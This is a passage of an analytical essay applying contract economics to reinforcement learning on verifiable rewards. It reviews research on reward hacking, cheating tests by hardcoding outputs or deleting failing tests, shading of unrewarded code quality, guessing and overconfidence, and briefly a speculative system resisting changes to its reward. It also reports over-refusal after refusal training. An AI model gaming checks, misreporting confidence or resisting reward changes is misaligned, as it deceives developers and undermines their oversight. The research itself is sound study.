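| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

Inspection alone does not explain the improvement, because the inspections had started two months before the announcement. Contractors also improved most on the items with the most weight in the rating. To discourage bribery, Acea randomly chose the inspection teams and the sites they visited each week.

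Decarolis and colleagues found no sign that performance worsened on whatever the rating left out, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that it would. Delays and cost overruns, which did not count towards the rating, did not get worse. Long blackouts became shorter, by about 43 minutes per customer a year compared with other Italian distributors, and short blackouts became less frequent. Leaks from Acea's water network, which was not part of the trial, did not fall relative to those of other companies.

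Acea was the only company that introduced the ratings, so something else it did at the time could have contributed to the fall in blackouts. Blackouts also depend partly on the quality of work that the engineers rated. The fall is therefore limited evidence about qualities that nobody could check, but it suggests that contractors had not merely learned to please the inspectors.

The improvement cost Acea little. Winning bids first fell by about 6 percent of the maximum price, probably because contractors needed work to earn a rating. Bids rose by about the same amount once nearly every contractor had a good rating, and they showed no statistically significant change over the whole period. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about prices, Decarolis and colleagues put the extra cost at €2.2 million a year, against a benefit of €6.6 million from shorter blackouts.

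They add €3.5 to €5.3 million a year for safer worksites, which seems much too high. The calculation implies that the ratings saved more than two lives a year, but a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in fifteen years.

Acea held only 36 rated auctions before its new managers returned to awarding contracts on price alone in 2011. Its lawyers feared that the ratings broke European procurement law, which generally requires a buyer to judge the bid rather than the bidder. Acea kept the inspections and let its engineers stop work on a site until the contractor had fixed any serious violation. This new power probably helped keep compliance high, so the promise of future contracts cannot fully explain compliance in the later years.

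The trial has limited relevance to noncontractible quality, because an inspector could check all 136 items. Acea could already have fined contractors for many of the failures but rarely did so, partly to avoid legal disputes. The ratings gave it a cheaper way to enforce its standards. Ratings would help less with the qualities that Albano and colleagues give as examples of what a contract cannot specify, such as the taste of catered food or how easy software is to use, because those ratings depend on opinion.

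Ratings based on opinion can also have less effect when suppliers can contest them. American federal agencies have used past performance in awarding contracts since the 1990s. Twenty years later, someone who had helped write the policy said in a piece for Brookings that the effect had been disappointing, because bidders' ratings seldom differed enough to decide who won. The writer blamed a rule that lets an unhappy contractor appeal to a more senior official. Officials can avoid these appeals by giving every contractor a good rating.

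### Making the builder run the building

A buyer can make a supplier responsible for maintaining what it builds, instead of threatening it with the loss of future work. Suppose the roofer has to keep the school's roof watertight for twenty years at a price agreed at the start. The cheap membrane still saves 10, but it will need replacing after twelve years. If replacing it costs the roofer 15, the roofer has a good reason to lay the better membrane, even though the contract doesn't mention membranes.

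The same contract can encourage other kinds of shading. Skylights often leak, so the roofer might save on repairs by leaving them out where the plans allow it. The classrooms would be dark, even though the roof stayed dry for twenty years. The electric fence in Hart's model of public-private partnerships poses the same danger, which is why Hart recommended a combined contract for services that the buyer can measure well.

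A combined contract also commits the buyer to one company for decades, so the buyer cannot easily threaten to switch. The arrangement protects quality only if the company survives long enough to pay the later costs. If a roofer saves money by using the cheap membrane and goes bankrupt in year eleven, the school has to replace it.

### Suppliers whose owners cannot take the profit

In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explain why an entrepreneur who wants to make money might still set up a nonprofit. The law forbids a nonprofit to distribute its profits, so the entrepreneur can benefit from them only through perks such as a pleasant office, shorter hours or generous travel. Because these perks are worth less to the entrepreneur than cash, there is less to gain by cutting quality, and customers who understand this will pay more for the service. If they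 pay enough, the entrepreneur is better off without the right to take profits.

This resembles a reduction in s, but the buyer does not have to write it into the contract. Suppose a manager values each dollar of such comforts at 60 cents. Even under a fixed price, this manager will work and shade like a for-profit supplier with s at 0.6, which was the best share in the earlier illustration of shading with r = 1 and d = 2. The nonprofit also avoids the accounting that cost sharing requires. But part of any surplus it spends on comforts is wasted, and the manager who has less reason to shade also has less reason to save money in useful ways.

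Florida's juvenile facilities fit this account. The nonprofit ones cost more than the for-profit ones, but the juveniles they held reoffended less. Nonprofits may also attract managers who care more about the people they serve, which would raise quality for a different reason. A buyer that prefers nonprofits should still check who benefits from their spending, because a manager can take profits out through a high salary or by buying from a relative's company.

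### Letting users leave

When users can go elsewhere, paying a supplier for each user it serves gives it a reason to maintain quality. The French bus operators that kept the fares had this incentive. Suppose a school caterer serves 1,000 meals a day and makes a profit of $1 on each. Cheaper ingredients would save 10 cents a meal, or $100 a day if every pupil kept buying lunch. But if more than about 90 pupils stopped, the caterer would earn less than before.

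A caterer that has to please pupils may serve more chips and fewer vegetables. When users cannot choose for themselves, as with many care home residents with dementia, a relative or independent adviser may be able to choose for them. The supplier then has more reason to maintain quality, but only in the aspects the adviser can see.

### A price that both sides accept as fair

The suppliers discussed so far cut quality to save money. Oliver Hart and John Moore consider a different motive in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). In their theory, a court can make someone follow the letter of a contract but not its spirit. Following the spirit costs little or nothing extra, so people do it willingly when they feel well treated. Someone who feels short-changed retaliates by following only the letter. Hart and Moore call this *shading*, and either side can do it. A supplier might stop offering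 helpful suggestions, and a buyer might become slow to answer questions or pay bills.

People judge what they deserve by the contract. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, so the more it leaves open, the more disappointed they can be. Both sides accept the terms they agreed to earlier, when each could still have dealt with someone else.

Suppose the school signs a roofing contract in spring for work in summer, when it will be too late to find another roofer. The roof is normally worth $150,000 to the school and costs the roofer $100,000. If they leave the price open until summer, the school will feel entitled to pay $100,000 and the roofer to receive $150,000. Whatever price they settle on, their disappointments will add up to $50,000. If each dollar of disappointment leads to 40 cents of damage, they lose $20,000.

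They could avoid this by fixing a price of 120 in spring, while several roofers are competing for the job. But by summer, the school may have fewer pupils, so the roof is worth only 120, or materials may have become more expensive, so the roof costs 130. In the second case, the roofer will refuse to work for 120, and the two sides lose the 20 they could have gained. A contract that allows any price between 120 and 130 lets the work go ahead every time. But in a normal summer, they would argue over the 10 between those two prices and lose 4.

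| Chance of each unusual case | Average loss with a price of 120 | Average loss with a range of 120 to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The fixed price is better than the range unless surprises are common. This example assumes that the two sides cannot renegotiate. If they could, the roofer might get a higher price when materials became expensive, but renegotiating could cause new resentment.

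Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in 2011. Sellers delivered low quality more often under contracts that allowed a range of prices than under fixed-price contracts, although low quality saved them no money. Competition before signing seemed to matter because it led people to accept the price as fair. The participants traded small sums with strangers, so the size of the effect may be quite different between a government and a contractor that have worked together for years.

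Measures that reduce resentment can encourage cost cutting. A price fixed in advance gives the two sides less to argue about, but it lets the supplier keep everything it saves by lowering quality. Cost-plus removes that incentive, but the parties may still quarrel over which costs were necessary. If competition drives the fixed price so low that the supplier later regards it as unfair, the supplier may lower quality both to save money and out of resentment.

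## What the contract models predict for verifiable rewards

A developer that trains a language model on a verifiable reward has much the same problem as the school with its roof, because the automatic check covers only part of what the developer wants. The contract models explain when a supplier neglects whatever the contract leaves out. Their results apply to AI only where the features that produce them have a counterpart in training, and several of those features have none.

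### The check as a contract

| Procurement | Training on a verifiable reward |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Developer |
| Supplier | The model, as training changes it |
| Terms that a court can enforce | The automatic check |
| Price | The reward for passing |
| Noncontractible quality | Readable code, for example, or admitted uncertainty |
| Shading | An answer that passes but is worse in ways the check ignores |

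Suppose two programs pass the same twenty unit tests, but one is short and clear while the other repeats the same block of code nine times. A programmer can see the difference in a minute, so readability is observable. But the tests check only the output, so both programs earn the same reward, just as the accounts showed a cost of 90 whether the roofer worked hard or used a cheap membrane.

Making code readable doesn't change a verifiable reward, but admitting ignorance can lower it. If the check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that answered and added that it was unsure would lose nothing.

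### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed treating a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, as an incomplete contract. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race.

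"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that gaps between the reward designers specify and what they want are routine and largely unavoidable, for roughly the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and covering the ones they do think of takes effort. Known training methods cannot reward some of the things they want, just as contracts cannot specify some kinds of quality. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose and fill it once they know more, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate.

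Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom help fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker will walk around it, knowing they would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot with the same reward and no other guidance would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can draw on norms outside the reward.

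A language model starts with more guidance than that robot. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) notes that it absorbs many signals about norms from its training text. It may comment its code before any reinforcement learning, because human programmers do. In this respect it is more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who does some unmeasured work without a bonus, than a supplier interested only in profit. How much of the habit remains after reinforcement learning depends on the reward.

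*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 proposal mostly a conceptual framework. That is fair, since the proposal doesn't calculate how much quality would be lost under an incomplete reward, though later work has tried to.

### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

Suppose a model has one unit of capacity to divide between x, which helps code pass its tests, and y, which makes the code readable. The work is worth √x + √y to the developer, so each extra bit of capacity given to either adds less than the one before, but the reward is only √x. At the start, x and y are both 0.25, and half the capacity is unused.

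| x | y | Reward, √x | Unrewarded value, √y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Using the idle capacity for x raises the true value from 1.00 to 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.41 that an even split would give. After that, x can grow only by taking capacity from y. Moving the last hundredth of the capacity from y to x raises the reward by 0.005 and lowers the value of readability by 0.1. When x has all the capacity, the reward has doubled and the true value is back to 1.00. The true value can also end below its starting point. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

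Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only J of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any rewarded attribute always raises the reward. A shared constraint limits which combinations of attribute levels are possible.

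Under these assumptions, if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could increase the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and raising a rewarded one, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Suppose that, for some level of true value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Some state in the set must then earn the highest reward within it. But taking a little from an omitted attribute in that state would earn a higher reward, so the states with the highest rewards lie outside the set. A system that keeps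 raising the reward will end up there, with a true value below u. The argument works for any u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In the example, y cannot fall below zero, so the true value cannot end below 1.00. If readability were worth the logarithm of y instead of its square root, the true value would fall without limit as y approached zero. The harm from poor readability is probably limited, because an unreadable program can be replaced for the cost of writing a new one. A program that leaks customers' medical records can do far more damage. The stronger theorem therefore fits security better than style when neither is rewarded.

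The example also assumes that the model uses its idle capacity before taking any from y. The reward doesn't guarantee this, since setting x at 0.5 earns 0.71 whether y stays at 0.25 or drops to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a system *efficient* if it gives up omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the reward. With an efficient system, a person who keeps revising the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most can ensure steady improvement. Another remedy is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes.

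Both remedies are hard to apply. In a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a referee observed that finding the attributes that matter most requires knowing the person's true preferences, and anyone who knew those could use them as the reward. The referee also noted that a system required to keep a growing tree at a constant height would have to keep cutting it.

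More basically, trained systems may not optimise as thoroughly as the paper's model assumes. Rohin Shah called the paper a "nice formalization" in the Alignment Newsletter, but added that maximising expected utility is not a great model of AI systems by default. Pass-or-fail checks are a more specific reason for doubt, because once a program passes every time, more capacity in x earns nothing and the reward gives no reason to take any from y. The theorems should therefore fit hard tasks, where the system still often fails, better than easy ones.

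### The multitask model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for a model that keeps some of its good habits. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to an AI system that divides a limited budget among several qualities, of which the evaluation covers only some. Each quality depends only on its own share of the budget, with diminishing returns. If w is what a quality is worth to the developer and r is the reward for it, the system behaves as if it gave the quality this weight:

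Checked quality: ρ·r + (1 − ρ)·w

Unchecked quality: (1 − ρ)·w

Here ρ measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's aims that the system has already absorbed. (Wang and Huang write λ, but that already stands for the social cost of public funds in Laffont and Tirole's model.) Wang and Huang claim only that the system's behaviour fits these weights, not that the system calculates them.

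Their main result is that for any ρ between 0 and 1, the system puts less into each unchecked quality than the developer would choose, as long as every quality receives something. The ratio of the system's weight to the developer's is 1 − ρ for unchecked qualities and higher for checked ones. An unchecked quality could therefore receive more than the developer would choose only if the budget were so plentiful that every checked quality did too, and the total would then exceed the budget.

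In the example with square roots, setting r and w at 1 gives these results:

| ρ | Share of capacity for readability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result corresponds to the last row. Wang and Huang prove that distortion is inevitable, but it can be small. At ρ = 0.5, the developer loses only about 5 percent of the best possible value.

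Their comparison is with the ideal division of the same budget, not with the system before training. If training also makes the model more capable, the budget grows. At ρ = 0.5, readability receives a fifth of the budget, so it would rise above its original 0.25 once the budget exceeded 1.25. Code could therefore become more readable during training but remain less readable than it would be under the ideal division.

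Wang and Huang also propose calculating, before release, which qualities a system will overinvest in. Their claim that it will overinvest in any checked quality whose reward exceeds its worth is not true in general. Take three qualities worth 1 each, with rewards of 2, 10 and 0, and set ρ at 0.5. With square roots as before, the qualities receive about 7, 92 and 1 percent of the budget. The first receives less than the ideal third, even though its reward is twice its worth, because the second quality's reward exceeds its worth by even more.

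Another of their results concerns tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the system uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the system passes the right search result to the right program. If every pair adds at least one quality, T tools add at least T + T(T − 1)/2. Suppose the developer can afford two checks per tool. With 5 tools, 10 checks cover two-thirds of 15 qualities, but with 20 tools, 40 checks cover only 19 percent of 210. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on checks grows as fast as the number of pairs.

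One could object that a single test of the finished work covers all these interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives feedback on only one dimension, but their model doesn't support this. The developer's true objective is also a single number, and a system rewarded with exactly that number would divide its budget perfectly. How well the system divides its budget depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many scores there are. A test of the final result would catch a bad handover between two tools if it spoiled the result, but not if it only exposed a password along the way.

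The larger limitation is that qualities in this model can only compete. A clearly organised program may be easier to get right, so rewarding correct programs could also make them clearer. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links would reduce the distortion, but maintain that some would remain. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula supports the stronger conclusion that the reward should be larger when the measured task helps the unmeasured one.

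### No payment and no rent

Laffont and Tirole's first argument for cost sharing has no counterpart in training. A roofer who turns down a job at 100 may accept it at 120, but adding 20 to the reward for both right and wrong answers would not help a model that fails to learn, because training depends on the differences between rewards. Stanczak and colleagues suggest that a language model also implicitly accepts or rejects its contract, and that rejection shows up as a failure to converge on the desired output, but this is a failure to learn rather than a refusal to take part.

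The model earns no information rent either. A developer may be as unsure of its model's capability as the regulator in Laffont and Tirole (1988) is of the firm's efficiency, but the developer doesn't have to leave the model a profit to get good work. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies the word "rent" to models trained on the scores of other models, but an undeserved score isn't money the developer has lost.

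In the bridge example, rent was the only reason to set s below 1. If an AI model earns no rent, the same reasoning would favour the strongest possible reward. The only argument for a weaker reward would then be that a strong one harms the qualities it doesn't reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a possible exception, which they call speculative. A far more capable system might withhold information or resist a change to its reward. Its developer might then have to "buy out" the old reward, as a buyer pays a supplier to change a contract, which would bring back something like rent.

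Other parts of the contract models are missing too. A roofer who skimps on quality may lose the next job, but lost customers affect a model's training only if the developer includes them in the reward. These formal models also include nothing like the resentment of Hart and Moore's short-changed supplier.

### What could play the part of s

A procurement contract states s as a number. Changing the size of the reward, the apparent counterpart of s in training, may have no effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes group relative policy optimisation as a prominent method for verifiable rewards. The method compares several attempts at the same task, and its standard form rescales the differences between their scores, so a reward of 10 points has the same effect as a reward of 1.

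A better candidate is the limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* uses an entropy term to limit the model's response to the reward. A common limit of this kind penalises departures from the original model's probabilities. Under that penalty and a pass-or-fail reward, the best response is to multiply the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one.

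Suppose half of a model's programs are clear and half are muddled, and that 40 percent of the clear ones and 60 percent of the muddled ones pass. If training multiplies the odds of passing by 3, the pass rate rises from 50 to 75 percent and the share of clear programs falls from 50 to 45 percent. If it multiplies the odds by 20, the pass rate rises to 95 percent and the share of clear programs falls to 41 percent. The share never falls below 40 percent, however strong the reward, because 40 percent of the passing programs are clear and all passing programs earn the same reward. If the clear programs had passed more often than the muddled ones, training would have made them more common.

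This is much milder than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which readability falls to its minimum. The difference comes from the restraint and the pass-or-fail reward. Real training may not reach this solution, and a model may discover answers it almost never gave before. But the calculation suggests a way to estimate the direction of the effect in advance, by checking whether the original model's clear programs pass more often than its muddled ones.

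Wang and Huang's ρ also resembles s, since a higher value means that the measured result has more influence. They propose estimating ρ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. A developer can choose s in a contract, but it can only influence ρ by changing the training and seeing what value results.

The closest match appears when a developer charges the model for computing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one costs the developer money. Suppose a correct program earns

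Reward = 1 − s × (cost of each token) × (number of tokens)

with the cost measured as a fraction of what a correct program is worth. At s = 0 the developer bears the whole cost of long answers, as a buyer does under cost-plus. At s = 1 the reward reflects the full cost of every token. If each token costs 0.0001, deleting 200 tokens of comments raises the reward by 0.02 at s = 1 and by nothing at s = 0. Deleting 200 tokens of pointless repetition has exactly the same effect. Here a single number again governs both useful savings and harmful ones, as in Laffont and Tirole's account of experience goods.

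### Who approves a shortcut

The prison model of Hart and colleagues depends on who must agree to a cost cut. A developer has more control over its model than a government has over a prison contractor, since it can change the reward, stop the training or discard the result. But training can involve vast numbers of attempts, and an update that favours a shortcut takes effect without anyone approving it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the capacity to do so). If a developer never reads the attempts, it has only formal authority over them.

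Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly revising the reward most resembles an owner's approval. At fixed intervals, a person sees what the system has done and can keep the reward, replace it or switch the system off. This protects quality only if the person can recognise the damage and acts before much of it has happened.

Such approval may have fewer drawbacks for a developer than for a government. A developer's veto doesn't reduce the reward for passing tests, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to improve the way public ownership does. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend. But if their verdicts become part of the reward, they become another check, and training will favour whatever wins approval.

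In the prison model, quality can also fall because the cost cut itself does harm, rather than because tasks compete for effort. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers does this kind of harm. It is useless on any other input, however much capacity the model that wrote it had to spare. A larger budget should help if the problem is competition for capacity, but it would not remove the reward for this kind of shortcut.

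### Predictions

To test any of these predictions, researchers need to measure the unrewarded quality with data not used in training, such as ratings from programmers who don't know which model wrote the code.

1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies that on hard tasks, overall quality will rise early in training and fall later while the reward keeps rising. Quality that continued to rise until the reward levelled off would count against this.

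2. Their proof requires that there always be more reward to gain. Unrewarded qualities should therefore fall more on tasks that the model often fails than on tasks that it already passes almost every time. Equal falls on both would count against this explanation.

3. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that training will improve unrewarded qualities that help a model pass the check and reduce those that get in the way. Researchers could classify the qualities beforehand by comparing the original model's passing and failing answers to the same tasks. The prediction fails if this classification does not predict which qualities rise and which fall.

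4. In Wang and Huang's model, adding a reward for one neglected quality will improve it at the expense of those that remain unchecked, if capacity stays the same. It would count against the model if the others held steady or improved.

5. Their model also implies that a larger budget for each answer will raise unrewarded qualities, if ρ does not change. If they stayed just as low with ample room, competition for capacity would be a poor explanation, and direct damage of the kind in Hart and colleagues' prison model would be more likely.

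6. Wang and Huang themselves predict that the same base model will lose more unchecked quality when it has more tools. Finding no such relationship, with similar tasks and the same number of checks per tool, would count against them.

7. Laffont and Tirole's account of experience goods implies that a higher charge per token will remove useful but unrewarded text, such as comments and warnings, along with the padding. The prediction fails if models cut only the padding.

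8. Hart and colleagues' model implies that giving reviewers a veto over shortcuts during training will protect the qualities they can see. Finding no more of those qualities than in a model trained without a veto would count against this.

9. Hart's model of public-private partnerships suggests that a model will write code that is easier to change if its reward also depends on later changes to the same code. It would count against this if such code were no easier to change than code from a model rewarded for one task at a time. The code might also become easier for the model to change but not for people, which would be the equivalent of Hart's electric fence.

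## What training on verifiable rewards has done to unrewarded quality

A model can earn a verifiable reward for poor work by cheating or by shading. *Cheating* means passing the check without doing the task, for example by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers, or by deleting a test that fails. *Shading* means doing the task but neglecting something the check doesn't measure. Cheating resembles an undetected breach of contract, and a developer can often stop it by improving the same check, for example with new test inputs. New inputs don't prevent shading, because a correct but muddled program will work on those too.

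Researchers have to train the same model in different ways and compare the results to find out whether the reward causes shading. Much of the research on honesty does this. Research on code more often grades finished commercial models, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that the reward functions of the leading reasoning models are undocumented. Such a model may write poor code because it picked up the habit from its training text, or good code because its developer rewarded quality.

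### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but its maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the maintainers' standard with automatic tests. METR gave 18 tasks from open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the maintainers' automatic tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, they found none that a project could merge as it stood.

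That was a tiny sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to address 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted scored 50 percent.

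Even on this more generous scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

Only part of this gap is shading. The maintainers rejected some changes for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, but they rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking something else, failures the tests had missed. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to criticism.

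Code quality has improved in some cases as models got better at passing tests. METR attributes most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet to better code quality, though it found OpenAI's GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference is uncertain and depends on which models METR includes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark's problems increasingly appear in training data, which can inflate test scores.

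Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainers would merge a code change. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and listed what a change must do before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets.

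One task produced a pure example of shading. It asked for a function that the whole program would use to print warnings to the error stream. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. If a programmer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings will move. Tests of the program's current output can't catch this flaw, because the output is exactly what the task requires.

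Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and puts more emphasis on requirements that the instructions leave unstated, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. These were some of the scores in October:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
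| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

These scores combine quality with correctness, because a change that doesn't work gets zero. A low score therefore does not show how much a model skimps on unrewarded quality, let alone whether reinforcement learning caused this.

Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning, so these two models in the table allow a comparison before and after that training. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4, where automatic checks decide whether the work functions, from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. The FrontierCode scores rose by about the same amount, 5.8 points on the older version and 6.2 on the newer one. These gains make a heavy loss of quality unlikely. But Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure quality and may well have rewarded quality in training too,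 so the comparison does not show what a reward based only on tests would have done.

### Questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but all the problems were solvable, so this reply always received 0.

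Shi and colleagues then tested the models on problems with missing information. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the problem gives the average of the rest. They had removed the starting number, so the erased number could not be determined. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models refused unanswerable problems less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30 to 8 percent on a set of 600 human-labelled unanswerable problems. The check would give these wrong answers no reward, so they do not cheat it. The model guesses because refusing earns no more reward than a wrong answer.

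Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward, and repeated the training. Each pair in the table gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for the mixture.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable maths problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
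| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The two runs differ only in the problems and what earned the reward on them, so the experiment shows that these differences caused the change in refusals. Rewarding refusals also did far more than repair the damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up refusing 85 percent of these problems, compared with 30 percent before any of this training. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training mixture.

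The models' new habit of refusing carried over to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although they had trained only on maths. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94 percent of these questions after the mixed training, compared with 1 percent after ordinary training.

Training on unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy on problems that do have answers. The drops were small on most tests. They were larger on the AMC test, but it has only 40 problems, so those figures are imprecise. When half the training problems were unanswerable, however, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55 to 45 percent. Faulty problems may have contributed. Another AI model had made the unanswerable versions, and Shi and colleagues judged only 87 percent of a sample to be sound, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for refusing to solve a solvable problem.

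A developer can also discourage guessing by scoring a wrong answer lower than no answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only if the chance is above 50 percent. The developer can set a stricter standard by raising the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), answering raises the model's average score only when its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 9, for example, sets that threshold at 90 percent.

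*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related reward scheme on medical and maths questions, penalising wrong answers and giving a partial reward for "I don't know". In two small models, a moderate reward for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

### Certain of everything

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, under two rewards. One paid only for correct answers. The other also scored the confidence q that the model stated, as a number between 0 and 1:

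Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises a model for being sure when wrong or unsure when right.

Answering the training questions required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of zero means, for example, that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time.

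| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness-only reward was better calibrated than the base model on the questions it trained for, even though calibration was not rewarded, probably only because its accuracy rose. If the models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error, which is about 93 percent for the base model and 100 percent after training. The trained model had become certain of every answer, but its accuracy rose more than its confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. On the other tests, confidence again rose from about 93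 to nearly 100 percent while accuracy hardly changed, so the gap widened.

The model's stated confidence also stopped indicating whether its answers were right. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the base model scored 0.54 and the model trained with the correctness-only reward scored 0.50. When the reward also scored confidence, the result rose to 0.69 and accuracy fell by less than a point.

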